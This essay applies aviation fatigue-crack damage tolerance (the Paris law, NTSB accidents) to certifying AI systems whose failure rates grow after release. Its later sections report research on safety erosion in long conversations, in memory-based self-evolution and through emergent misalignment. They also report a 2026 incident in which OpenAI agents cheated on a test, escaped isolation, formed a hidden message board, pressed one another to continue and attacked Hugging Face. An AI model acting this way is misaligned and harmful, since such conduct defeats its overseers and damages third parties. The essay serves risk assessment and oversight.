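The older approach in aviation, called safe life, assumed that a new part had no defects. Engineers estimated how long a crack would take to start, divided that by a safety factor, and retired the part at that age. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), General Electric used this method for the front fan disk of its CF6-6 jet engine and calculated that a defect-free disk would run for at least 54,000 cycles before a fatigue crack began. The FAA allowed a third of that, 18,000 cycles. The calculation did not include crack growth, because engineers assumed the disk had no defects that could grow.

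Another approach, fail-safe design, adds enough extra structure to hold an aircraft together after one part has failed. James (2014) illustrates the progress by comparing two accidents. In 1954, a de Havilland Comet broke up completely at about 35,000 feet because of a fatigue crack. In 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost about 5.5 metres of its cabin skin at 24,000 feet, and the crew still landed it, although a flight attendant died. Fail-safe designers could not at first predict how long a cracked part would last. Research in the 1960s showed how to do this by relating a crack's growth to the range of stress intensity at its tip. The US Air Force made damage tolerance a design requirement in the 1970s, and the FAA did the same for new airliners in 1978.

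Welded structures came to be assessed in a similar way. In 1970 the British Standards Institution set up a committee to write acceptance rules based on fitness for purpose, as an alternative to workmanship limits. According to Wiesner and colleagues, the committee published PD 6493 in 1980. It gave engineers a procedure for calculating whether a flaw would grow enough to cause failure within the design life. PD 6493 was a "Published Document", which has less force than a standard, and the parties to a contract had to agree to use it.

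Britain's electricity generating board had meanwhile developed its own method for nuclear vessels and large rotors. It assessed both brittle fracture and overload on a single diagram. The 1991 edition of PD 6493 combined the two approaches. Its successor, BS 7910, appeared in 1999 with new crack growth rates for steel in air, in seawater and at high temperatures. For steel corroding freely in seawater, the guide recommends assuming that even the smallest stress range makes a crack grow.

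Workmanship limits remain in use alongside the BS 7910 approach, according to WJE's *Recommendations for Developing Alternative Flaw Acceptance Criteria for Structural Steel Welds*. The two can also be combined. The National Academies' *Findings and Application* reports a study in which researchers used BS 7910 to calculate critical flaw sizes for typical bridge welds, as a basis for revised acceptance criteria. An inspector with such criteria can still work from a table, but its limits come from fracture mechanics instead of from what an average welder can achieve.

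### The Paris law and a worked example

To calculate a crack's life, engineers need a rule for how fast it grows. Most use the Paris law, named after the American engineer Paul Paris:

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m, where ΔK = YΔσ√(πa)

- a is the depth of the crack and N is the number of load cycles, so da/dN is the growth per cycle.
- Δσ is the stress range, the highest stress in a cycle minus the lowest.
- ΔK is the resulting range of the stress intensity factor at the crack tip.
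- Y is the shape factor used above, and π is about 3.14.
- C and m are constants that laboratories find by growing cracks in specimens, as TWI's *Fatigue crack growth testing* explains.

According to Engineering Library's *Fatigue Crack Growth and Life Prediction*, C and m depend on the material, its environment, the temperature and the ratio of the lowest stress to the highest. For many engineering materials, m is between 2 and 4. Long cracks do not grow when ΔK is below a threshold value.

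Take a steel part whose stress swings between 100 and 200 MPa, so that Δσ is 100 MPa. Let C be 1.65 × 10⁻¹¹ (with growth in metres per cycle and ΔK in MPa√m), m = 3, Y = 1.12 and the critical size 25 mm. Because the crack speeds up as it deepens, the engineer has to add up the cycles it spends at every size between its starting depth a₀ and the critical depth a_c. With Y held constant and m = 3, the total is

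N = 2 × (1/√a₀ − 1/√a_c) / (C × Y³ × Δσ³ × π^1.5)

The denominator is 0.000129, so a 2 mm crack (a₀ = 0.002 m) reaches the critical size after 2 × (22.36 − 6.32) / 0.000129 ≈ 248,500 cycles.

| Starting crack | Life at a stress range of 100 MPa | Half of that life | Life at a stress range of 120 MPa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 392,000 cycles | 196,000 cycles | 227,000 cycles |
| 2 mm | 248,500 cycles | 124,000 cycles | 144,000 cycles |
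| 5 mm | 121,000 cycles | 61,000 cycles | 70,000 cycles |

Finding smaller cracks extends the calculated life much more than making the part tougher. If inspectors can find a 1 mm crack instead of a 2 mm one, the life rises by 58 per cent. If the part can tolerate a 50 mm crack, twice the original limit, the life from 2 mm rises by only 12 per cent. The starting size matters more because a crack spends most of its life small. At its initial rate, the 2 mm crack would take about 87,000 cycles to deepen by a millimetre, but at 25 mm it would take fewer than 2,000. Halfway through its life, it is still only 4.9 mm deep. An engineer who assumed that the initial rate would continue, as in the formula T < (L − d) / g, would predict a life of about two million cycles, eight times too long.

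The result is even more sensitive to load. Because m is 3, a stress range 20 per cent higher makes the crack grow 1.2³ = 1.73 times as fast, which divides every calculated life by 1.73. If the peak stress also rises by 20 per cent, the critical size falls to about 17 mm, and the life from 2 mm drops to about 132,000 cycles. An inspection at 124,000 cycles, half the life originally calculated, would then come only about 8,000 cycles before the part broke. With loads 25 per cent higher than assumed, the part would break after about 115,000 cycles, before the inspection.

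The Paris law is a fit to test results, and its constants can vary. *Incomplete self-similarity and fatigue-crack growth* (Ritchie, 2005) re-examined earlier suggestions that they vary with the size of the specimen. Johnston tested a modern steel at TWI and found that cracks grew more slowly on average than BS 7910's mean curves predict. Engineers usually allow for such variation by assuming fast growth. According to Afshari, a common choice is the best estimate plus two standard deviations. The C in the worked example gives growth roughly twice as fast as the BS 7910 mean curve for steel in air.

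Space engineers instead use average growth rates but require the part, with its assumed crack, to survive four times its service life. In the example, that would limit the service life to about 62,000 cycles. Shimizu, Goyal and colleagues report in *Proposed Reliability-Based Damage Tolerance Guidelines for Space Systems* that engineers disagree about what the factor of four covers. Some count only variation in the metal, while others include differences between individual parts and errors in the stress calculations. The factor may be a sensible margin, but nobody can tell how much of it a particular error would use up.

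### A table first, then a calculation

Section XI of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) boiler and pressure vessel code covers the inspection of nuclear plants in service, and it combines fixed limits with growth calculations. US federal regulations incorporate editions of the code and some of its supplementary "code cases" (eCFR).

An inspector first compares a flaw with a table of acceptable sizes. If the flaw is within the limit, the component stays in service without further calculation. If it is larger, the operator can repair or replace the component or try to show by calculation that it is still safe. ASME's *Pipe Specific Evaluation Procedures and Acceptance Criteria for Flaws* (2004), a code case that is no longer active, let operators use such calculations to justify keeping a pipe in service until the next inspection or the end of its life.

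When an operator keeps a flawed component in service based on a calculation, Section XI generally requires inspectors to re-examine the flaw over the next three inspection periods, about ten years in all. If the flaw has not grown significantly, the component returns to its ordinary inspection schedule. These examinations compare the flaw's actual growth with the prediction. If it grows faster than predicted, the operator has evidence that the assumed loads, the assumed growth rate or the original measurement was wrong.

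The arrangement saves effort because engineers need to analyse only the flaws that exceed the table. But a flaw that inspectors miss is neither compared with the table nor analysed. Doctor, Cumblidge and colleagues (2013) report that Section XI used to prescribe ultrasonic examinations in great detail, until field experience showed that examinations were missing defects in pipes and vessels. The code now requires inspectors to prove on test pieces that they can find flaws.

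The failure limit can also change while a component is in service. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains that neutron radiation makes a reactor vessel's steel more brittle near the core. As the steel loses toughness, the critical crack size shrinks, so a crack comes closer to causing failure even if it has not grown. The NRC's rules therefore call for data on each plant's steel as well as inspections for cracks.

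### A crack that inspectors missed: United Airlines Flight 232

In July 1989 the front fan disk of a DC-10's tail engine broke apart in flight. The failure disabled all three hydraulic systems that powered the flight controls, and the crew struggled to reach the airport at Sioux City, Iowa. According to the NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 232 McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*, 111 of the 296 people on board died.

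The disk was one of the CF6-6 parts with a safe life of 18,000 cycles, which was calculated on the assumption that the parts had no defects. But a small, brittle, nitrogen-rich spot had formed in the disk when the titanium was made, and a fatigue crack grew from there. United's inspectors examined the disk six times using a fluorescent liquid that seeps into surface cracks and glows under ultraviolet light. The last examination was in April 1988, 760 cycles before the accident. By then the crack was nearly half an inch (12 mm) long at the surface, and the NTSB concluded that it was detectable. Investigators found traces of the inspection liquid inside it.

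Investigators could not establish why the inspector missed the crack. The disk hung from a cable that covered part of its central hole, where the crack was, and the inspector may not have turned the disk far enough to expose it. Loose powder may also have obscured the crack. Cracks were rare in that part of the disk, so the inspector may have given it little attention. None of these possibilities involves a mistake about crack growth, but the accident undermines damage tolerance as much as safe life, because a damage-tolerant disk would have depended on the same inspector. The NTSB found that a similar inspection at Delta Air Lines missed a detectable crack in an engine hub, leading to an accident that killed two passengers in 1996.

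After the Sioux City accident, General Electric calculated how fast a crack in the disk would grow, which had not been done when the safe-life limit was set. With the disk still in the engine, mechanics could use an ultrasonic method to find a crack as small as 0.2 inches (5 mm) at the most highly stressed corner. Such a crack would break the disk in about 650 cycles. The FAA required many operators to repeat this inspection at least every 500 cycles, an interval longer than half the crack's growth life (325 cycles), until they could do a more thorough inspection. That inspection required removing the disk but could find a crack half as large, 0.1 inches, which would take 1,500 cycles to reach the critical size, more than twice as long.

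The FAA's order required no further ultrasonic inspections after a disk had passed the thorough one. But General Electric estimated that a crack just too small to find could break the disk after about 1,500 more cycles. The company promised to replace the affected disks before then. The NTSB wanted the FAA to require further limits or inspections instead of relying on that promise.

### Stresses higher than expected: Southwest Airlines Flight 1380

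On 17 April 2018, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a Boeing 737 flying from New York to Dallas. A piece of the engine's casing struck the fuselage near a window, the window came out, and a passenger died. The NTSB's *Left Engine Failure and Subsequent Depressurization* (2019) traces the break to a fatigue crack at the blade's root. Normal engine loads had produced higher stresses in the root than the engine's designers expected. Possible reasons included friction, damaged or uneven coatings, and the loss of protective compression in the metal's surface.

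A growing crack can leave a fine line on the metal for each cycle. Investigators counted these lines and estimated that the crack had grown over about 20,000 flights, according to an NTSB presentation on the accident. The blade had made 10,712 flights since its last overhaul in 2012, so the crack had already been growing for about 9,300 flights when inspectors checked the blade at that overhaul. The NTSB concluded that the crack was probably still too small for the inspectors' method to detect. This failure differed from the one at Sioux City. The inspectors may have done everything correctly, but the crack began earlier than anyone expected and had time to reach the critical size after the inspection.

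Another Southwest engine had lost a blade in the same way in August 2016. The engine's maker then introduced more sensitive inspections, and by August 2019 these had found 15 more cracked blades. Such discoveries let operators remove the cracked parts, and also show whether the assumed stresses are wrong across the whole fleet. Shimizu and colleagues warn that a calculated reliability covers only the causes of failure included in the calculation. Even a precise-looking result would therefore not have revealed the extra stress in these blades.

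Even when engineers can predict growth well, they may leave too long between inspections. In February 2021 a fan blade broke on United Airlines Flight 328 near Denver, causing an engine fire but no injuries. Airlines had to inspect such blades every 6,500 cycles, but this one failed 2,979 cycles after its last inspection. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, surface contamination and a manufacturing irregularity had shortened the blade's life to less than a quarter of normal. Inspectors in 2016 had attributed faint signs of the crack to camera noise or loose dirt. Once such cracks were large enough to detect, however, they grew at fairly stable and predictable rates. Airlines now repeat the original inspection every 1,000 cycles and do a more sensitive ultrasonic one every 275. Japan's Transport Safety Board also blamed inadequate inspection methods and intervals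 for the fracture of another hollow fan blade.

### What the method needs, and what AI can supply

A growth calculation requires a measurable flaw, a growth law based on tests, known loads, and a known failure limit. For AI systems, some of these are partly available.

For an AI system, the counterpart to crack length is usually a failure rate. A developer can measure this rate if the harm is well defined, such as an agent deleting files without permission, and happens often enough to count. But the rate depends on which tasks the testers choose, whereas a crack has a length whether or not anyone loads the part. One rate may also combine several unrelated flaws, which may grow differently.

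AI has no general counterpart to the Paris law, and little in an AI system grows as regularly as the Patriot's clock error. A developer could run something like a laboratory fatigue test by putting copies of an agent through weeks of simulated work and measuring the failure rate as their memories fill. The resulting growth curve would apply to one model in one set-up. Engineers can apply results from one batch of steel to the next because the batches are similar, but a new AI model may differ much more from its predecessor, so the developer might have to measure the curve again.

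Calculating how fast a flaw will grow requires knowing the loads it will face. These are easier to record for AI than for metal, because an operator can log every request and action, while few aircraft parts carry their own sensors. But the logs only cover past use, and a company can give an agent new tools or customers within a day. Some users also deliberately search for inputs that make the system fail and keep using them, which has no equivalent in metal fatigue.

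This method needs a known failure limit. An engineer can calculate a critical crack size from toughness and stress, but for an AI system, someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable. A shop that uses an agent to issue refunds can put a price on wrong payments and set a limit. If the harm is helping someone build a biological weapon, even one case may be too many, so the limit L may be below d, the smallest failure rate that tests could detect. The condition d + g × T < L then fails even if the growth rate g is zero, however short the evaluation interval T is.

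### Whether the comparison is empty without a growth law

A serious objection is that nobody can calculate T without the missing growth law, g. On this view, an expiry date on an AI certificate is a guess presented as engineering, and the inequality only makes it look rigorous.

The best reply is that a certifier needs only an upper bound on growth, not an exact law. Engineers often use such bounds too, by assuming a rate deliberately faster than the measured average. An operator can sometimes impose a bound by design. Suppose an agent's memory is the only thing that changes, and the operator clears it after every 500 tasks. The developer can then test fresh copies, copies that have completed 499 tasks, and some in between. These tests measure the failure rate after growth directly, so the developer doesn't need an equation for the growth. The test tasks still have to resemble real use, just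 as a fatigue test has to use realistic loads.

If the operator cannot reset the system and the developer has not tested it over a long period, the inequality still limits the certificate to the amount of use the tests covered. A developer who wants a longer certificate has to show why growth will stay small.

Shortening the inspection interval does not solve the problem of flaws that grow suddenly. A crack has to pass through 5 mm and 10 mm on its way to 25 mm, so an inspection partway through its growth can catch it. An AI system's failure rate can go from negligible to unacceptable in an hour if someone publishes a successful attack or the operator installs a bad update. More frequent evaluations reduce the time such a flaw goes unnoticed, but they cannot ensure that one takes place between the first sign of trouble and the harm.

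## Identifying what can grow in a deployed AI system

A certifier has to know what could grow before assigning a value to the growth rate g. In a steel part, it is mostly cracks. In an AI system, harmful behaviour can become more frequent after release in at least six ways, and a limit that works for one may have no effect on another.

### States, profiles and six routes

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues give a notation for a system that changes in use. They divide use into sessions, such as separate conversations, and each session into turns. The system's state after turn t of session s is z_{s,t}, and each turn updates it according to the input, the output and any feedback. The system draws its answer to an input x from a probability distribution p(· | z_{s,t}, x), so the probabilities of different answers to the same question can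 change between week one and week ten. In a frozen system the state always equals its starting value, z_{0,0}, so these probabilities depend only on the question.

They distinguish three levels of continual learning by where the system keeps what it has learned:

- **CL1, in-context:** information builds up during a session and disappears when the session ends.
- **CL2, storage-based:** the system writes to an external store, such as a chatbot's memory, and reads from it in later sessions.
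- **CL3, parameter-based:** experience in use changes the weights or other parameters of the system.

CL1 and CL2 are already in wide use, while changing weights after release is mostly a research topic. One system can combine all three.

The state is far too large to inspect directly, so Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating a simpler summary of it, the behavioural profile b_{s,t}. The profile consists of capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as how often it refuses harmful requests). They treat a system's tools and permissions separately, as "affordances".

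The three levels give a certifier only half the list, because a frozen system can also become more dangerous. Let F(t) be the share of requests at time t that lead to harm:

F(t) = Σ qₜ(x) × h(zₜ, x, Aₜ)

The sum runs over all possible requests x. In it, qₜ(x) is the share of requests that are x, and h is the probability that the system responds harmfully to x, given its state zₜ and its affordances Aₜ (which here include the computing resources it may use). Even if z never changes, F can rise because q or A changes.

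| Route | What changes | What a certifier can count |
|---|---|---|
| Long sessions | Context, part of z | Turns or amount of text since the session began |
| Stored memory | External store, part of z | Tasks since the operator last cleared the store |
| Changed weights | Weights, part of z | Training updates since the evaluated version |
| Better prompting, tools and computing | A | Computing per task, tools added |
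| New users, inputs and permissions | q and A | Mix of requests, permissions granted |
| Spread between instances | z in many running copies | Copies that share a channel |

### Context that builds up in a long session

A language model responds to the whole text of a session, known as its context, not just the latest message. If it makes a small concession to a persistent user at turn 5, that concession is still part of its input at turn 50.

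*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) measured how often models reply safely when the other party keeps pressing for unsafe answers. Nearly all replies were safe in the opening turns, but only about 45 per cent were safe by depth 11, an average drop of more than 5 percentage points a turn. The researchers then followed 50 sampled conversations from each set to depth 101, and repeated this 50 times for each combination of model and prompt. The lowest rate of safe replies they observed was 15 per cent, from Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B.

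In the long conversations, the user's messages generally became safer while the model's replies kept getting worse. If only the latest message mattered, the replies should have improved too, so something earlier in the conversation was probably still affecting them. The researchers do not claim that accumulated context was the only cause. Most customers are not trying to break the system, so a certifier could treat these figures as a pessimistic estimate of the growth rate in ordinary use.

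Context length can matter even without an attacker. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested agents with different amounts of padding in their context. Performance had fallen sharply by the time the context reached about 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), even in models built to accept more than a million. Refusal rates changed unpredictably, and some models refused significantly more often after certain amounts of padding. A growth curve for one model may therefore have the wrong shape, or even the wrong direction, for another. Refusal rates can also mislead because they combine agents that decline a task at once with agents that stop after starting it.

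This route is the easiest to limit because ending the session removes the context, much as rebooting reset the Patriot's clock. An operator could end every session at 50 turns, and the developer could test sessions of that length. But an agent working for days on one job cannot restart every 50 turns without losing its place. If it saves a summary for the next session, flaws can grow through that saved memory instead.

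### Memory kept from one session to the next

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested how stored experience affects an agent's safety. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large model from Alibaba, worked through a standard set of software-repair tasks for three rounds and recorded the strategies it found useful. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code, with and without these strategies in its prompt. With the strategies, refusals fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent presumably tried to comply and failed.

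Nobody had attacked the agent or changed its weights, and its notes came from ordinary repair work. The researchers measured only before and after, so the loss could have come gradually or all in one round. The notes also made the prompt longer, which may account for some of the loss.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models hand-written records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, including the feedback each action had received. In more than 60 per cent of the 40 test cases, models including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions that had scored well before but went against the interests of the user or the business. One medical agent, whose records favoured reassurance, suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Hand-written records can show how much damage a bad memory does, but not how often ordinary use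 produces one. The researchers also simulated 100 rounds of conversation and saw similar results, but they tracked safety with only ten test questions at a time, so one changed answer moved the rate by 10 percentage points.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) later tested the same effect and describes the loop that causes it. The agent stores interactions that earned good feedback and retrieves the most similar ones when a new task arrives. An action that pleased a customer once becomes more likely next time, and if it pleases again, the agent stores a second example. An agent can learn to give refunds this way because customers like them.

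Agents can also store tools they have written or downloaded. Shao and colleagues found that agents created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in over 76 per cent of cases, and failed to identify and reject malicious outside tools nearly 93 per cent of the time. A faulty stored tool can do harm each time the agent reuses it for a similar task.

An operator can limit an agent's memory by clearing it on a schedule or deleting entries after a certain age. If the memory is plain text, a person can read it and remove a single bad entry. Testing an agent whose memory has built up over months is harder. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in a series on learning agents, notes that developers could construct an artificial memory of the same size, but would struggle to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that develop over months of real work. Keeping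 memories for only a few weeks limits how much the memory can grow and makes a realistic test possible.

### Changed weights

A model's learned tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), nothing protects the "safety weights" when later training changes the rest. The paper describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from users' reactions. Many users who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose and are satisfied when the assistant gives in. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant learns to refuse less often, though nobody intended this.

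Experiments have found similar losses when models train themselves. Shao and colleagues trained two small models for 200 steps with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. They tested the models' responses to harmful requests every 10 steps, and the share of safe responses trended downward as training went on. SEAgent, a system that trained itself to operate a computer, refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before this training but did neither afterwards.

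These results may overstate the risk to a finished commercial model. One of the two models in the 200-step test was a base model, which has not had the later training that normally teaches refusals, so it had less safety to lose. But every model that Shao and colleagues tested after training on its own data had become less safe.

Narrow training can also have surprisingly broad effects. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Betley and colleagues (2025), cited by Pacchiardi and colleagues, fine-tuned models on a specific kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The models became misaligned in unrelated contexts, meaning that their goals or behaviour departed from what their developers and users intended. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In a harmless case, rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" personality also made it mention goblins more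 often.

The results from Betley and colleagues show that a certifier must retest more than the subject of the new training. A company that fine-tunes a model on computer code may also change how it answers questions about medicine or money. The results do not show how often ordinary fine-tuning has this effect, because the researchers chose the bad examples deliberately.

Freezing the weights sets g to zero for this route. If a developer changes them in separate updates, it can evaluate each new version before releasing it. For models that learn continuously, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests "drift bounds", which would require a new evaluation whenever a model moved too far from the tested version. It admits that nobody has fully developed such bounds. Emergent misalignment suggests that they will be difficult to set, because the amount of training may be a poor guide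 to how much behaviour has changed.

### Whether repeated modification leads to misalignment

The results of these experiments may reflect a general tendency. The alignment drift hypothesis holds that an aligned system will probably become misaligned if people, or the system itself, modify it often enough. If the hypothesis is true, a certifier should assume that g is above zero for any system that learns in use, even if tests have not yet found any growth.

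*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* provides most of the premises for this hypothesis. Developers can choose training material with alignment in mind before release, but an agent that keeps learning after release learns whatever makes it succeed at its job. Some jobs reward bad behaviour. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and an agent with similar incentives might do the same. The changes outlast the session because the agent keeps them in its memory or weights.

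An agent could also change its values without bad incentives. It might find that helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes conflict, and replace them with a simpler principle that covers all three. The post compares this with people who start from common-sense morality and become utilitarians. The agent's developers would have trouble predicting whether the new principle would be an improvement or appalling.

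The post raises several doubts of its own. It expects only some jobs to reward misalignment, and it is "cautiously optimistic" that character training, which gives a model stable values and a stable personality, will become hard to override. A developer could repeat this training during deployment, perhaps daily. The post also reports that several other researchers disagree with its view on whether agents will reflect on their goals at all. It considers the danger much greater when changes to a system are unlimited and unreadable than when they are small and stored as text.

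Much therefore depends on whether anything corrects the drift. Let eₙ be the rise in the failure rate after n updates, δ the amount that each update adds, and c the share of the existing rise that the developer's corrections remove each time:

eₙ₊₁ = (1 − c) × eₙ + δ

Without correction, c is zero and the rise after n updates is nδ, which grows without bound. With any constant correction, the rise levels off at δ/c. In the earlier invented example, model B started at 1 harmful action per 10,000 tasks, gained 0.5 a week, and had a limit of 10. If weekly retraining removes 10 per cent of the rise, the rate levels off at 6 and B stays within its limit. If it removes only 5 per cent, the rate approaches 11 and B eventually exceeds the limit.

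Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend "contractive" update rules, which have this self-correcting property and make long-term behaviour more predictable. Shao and colleagues ran Absolute-Zero as its developers had published it, without repeated safety training, so their results support the claim that uncorrected learning can erode safety but do not show that correction would fail. For now, the hypothesis is a good reason to ask developers how they correct drift, but only weak grounds for assuming that every learning system will become misaligned.

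### More capability from the same weights

Without changing a model's weights, an operator can make it more capable by writing better instructions, adding tools, or letting it compute for longer on each task. Developers use the term "harness" for the software that supplies all this.

Some of the best evidence on this route comes from a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* found that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and join the unauthorised activity. Some agents had reasoning budgets far larger than any available in OpenAI's products, so a certificate based on tests with a small budget would have been a poor guide to their behaviour.

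The harness made an even larger difference. After the incident, OpenAI created a test of how readily a model attacks computer systems outside its task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs in the production ChatGPT harness with its standard instructions. The technical report describes the experiments as preliminary, and "can fall" probably refers to the more favourable results. But a customer who moved a model from a protective harness to a bare one would reverse this reduction. At a factor of 100, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would rise to 1 in 100 as soon as the customer switched, with no change to the model.

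A certifier can limit this route by naming the harness version, the tools and the maximum compute per task in the certificate, and requiring tests at that maximum. The operator then has to ask the certifier before changing any of them. This works only while somebody controls how people run the model. Once the weights can be downloaded, users can choose any harness and as much compute as they can pay for.

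### New users, tasks and permissions

A system whose weights, memory and harness stay the same can still fail more often if people start giving it different work. In the test that led to the Hugging Face incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), and some may have been impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a task that a model had solved before.

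If the same ratio applied to an agent in ordinary service, and such tasks rose from 1 per cent of its work to 10 per cent, its overall failure rate would almost quadruple. Nobody has shown that the ratio holds in other settings, but very hard or broken tasks could plausibly become more common. If a database goes offline, for example, hundreds of routine jobs may become impossible until somebody repairs it. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up, and some turned to riskier methods as they kept working.

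Permissions affect how much harm each failure does. If a shop raises its agent's refund limit from 50 dollars to 5,000, the agent may make wrong payments no more often, but each one can cost 100 times as much. The shop can therefore tolerate fewer mistakes, which lowers the failure limit L in the inequality.

Operators control permissions completely, so a certificate can list them and require a new evaluation before anyone extends them. Operators have less control over what users ask. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that an attacker could steer a learning system with a series of requests that each look harmless, such as chemistry questions that gradually weaken its refusals. An operator can refuse certain kinds of work or compare the current mix of requests with the mix evaluators tested, but neither measure will reliably stop a patient attacker.

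### Spread from one instance to another

A company may run thousands of copies, or instances, of one model at once. If they share files, memories or messages, the output of one becomes the input of another, and a behaviour that begins in one instance can spread to many others.

Suppose each instance that picks up a behaviour passes it to R others on average. If R is 0.8, one case leads to an average of five in total, counting the original, and the behaviour dies out. If R is 1.2, one case leads to an average of about 225 after 20 rounds, and the number is still growing. A modest increase in contact between instances can therefore turn a rare behaviour into a widespread one. A shared message board can greatly increase R, because hundreds of instances may read the same note.

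Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that such spread is the most plausible way for widespread, deliberate misalignment to arise in the near future. A model might develop harmful goals only in rare situations that testers never create, such as an unusually ambitious real-world task. An instance with a long-term goal would then have a reason to pass it on, because success would be more likely if more instances pursued it. It could do so through shared code, memory files or the internet. The post gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on X.

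The post calls such an outcome "quite unlikely right now" because current models plan poorly over long periods and are not stealthy or reliable enough, but it predicts that these barriers will weaken. Of the company risk reports and model documents the post reviews, only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos explicitly discussed misalignment spreading during deployment, so the other companies stated no estimate of g for this route.

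### The Hugging Face incident: growth or exposure

The July incident is the clearest large example of spread so far. During training runs in May, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving notes for one another in an internal software store. After an outage in early July, the company took the store offline and rebuilt it, which wiped the notes. OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the next evening agents had created a new message board.

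In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research report that more than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack sped up, over 90 per cent quickly joined it. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model, and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

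The agents were trying to cheat on their test, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. In their written reasoning, they often described the attack as unethical or outside their task. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped for this reason, then continued after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records. They warn that this analysis probably contains errors they did not catch.

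There is good evidence that the incident exposed an existing flaw in the model. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that cheating and probing of computer systems had become more common as training went on. The total rate of unauthorised communication had stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. The July test then combined very hard tasks, large reasoning budgets and reduced safeguards, and the behaviour appeared on a large scale. This explanation depends on OpenAI's account, because the independent investigation did not cover the training history.

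Yet the agents' capacity to do serious harm grew during the incident, through the messages that connected them and without any further training. One agent's request for help led to an attack by hundreds of agents in three days. They divided up the work, adopted one another's goals, and did things that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done. The tendency to cheat and communicate was already in the weights, so an evaluator who tested each agent alone could have measured its tendencies correctly and still badly underestimated the danger of the group.

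The incident also shows that a reset may not fix a problem permanently. Rebooting a Patriot battery worked because the whole error was in its clock. Wiping the message board removed the agents' accumulated notes, but the research model had been trained while the first board existed, and the agents rebuilt the board about a day after testing resumed. To limit spread, an operator has to separate the instances or control every channel between them, as OpenAI had intended to do.

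The incident gives Redwood's argument strong evidence that behaviour can spread quickly between instances, but much weaker evidence about long-term goals, because these agents were mostly trying to pass a test.

### Gradual growth and sudden change

Flaws that come from context, memory or self-training often grow gradually enough to give warning, but the warning may be short in calendar time. A conversation can reach turn 11 within minutes, so a monthly evaluation would come too late. The operator has to count turns, tasks or updates instead of days.

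Other changes, such as a new harness, a fine-tuned version or a wider permission, happen in a single step. Someone decides to make them, so a certificate can require an evaluation first. User attacks and spread between instances are harder to handle because nobody schedules them.

The Hugging Face incident involved both gradual and sudden change. The agents left their first note on 12 May, gained unauthorised internet access by 26 May, and caused the outage on 4 July. OpenAI therefore had failure precursors for more than seven weeks. But on 11 July, hundreds of agents switched from other work to the attack within a day. A certifier who had followed the training runs could have seen this coming, though it would have seemed sudden to one who looked only at that day.

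Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two reasons why even careful forecasts of a learning system might fail. First, the system may be sensitive to small differences, as the weather is. If the difference between two nearly identical systems doubled every week, measuring the starting state twice as accurately would give only one more week of reliable prediction. Second, the system may have several stable patterns of behaviour, called attractors. A thousand simulated histories might all settle into a safe pattern even though a rare sequence of inputs would lead to a dangerous one.

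No number of good histories can rule out such a danger, though a single bad one would prove it exists. Pacchiardi and colleagues stress that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in real AI systems. They suggest letting a system accumulate experience only within the range where forecasts have proved reliable, and pausing or reversing its learning when the forecasts stop being reliable. If a route can produce a sudden jump, a certifier has no meaningful value of g to use in the inequality. The certificate then has to prohibit the change until someone has tested it, or require a barrier that blocks the route.

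## Estimating what a pre-release evaluation can miss

The certifier's inequality starts from d, the worst flaw that the evaluation could have missed, but the evaluation result does not include d. If an inspector reports no cracks, the certifier still needs to know how often that inspector, with that equipment, misses a crack.

### Probability of detection

Engineers measure this by experiment. They collect parts with flaws of known sizes, have inspectors examine them in the usual way, and record the share the inspectors find at each size. A curve fitted to the results gives the probability of detection, POD(a), the proportion of all cracks of size a that the inspection will find. Shimizu and colleagues explain that each curve applies to only one inspection method, with particular equipment and settings, on one material, surface finish and part shape.

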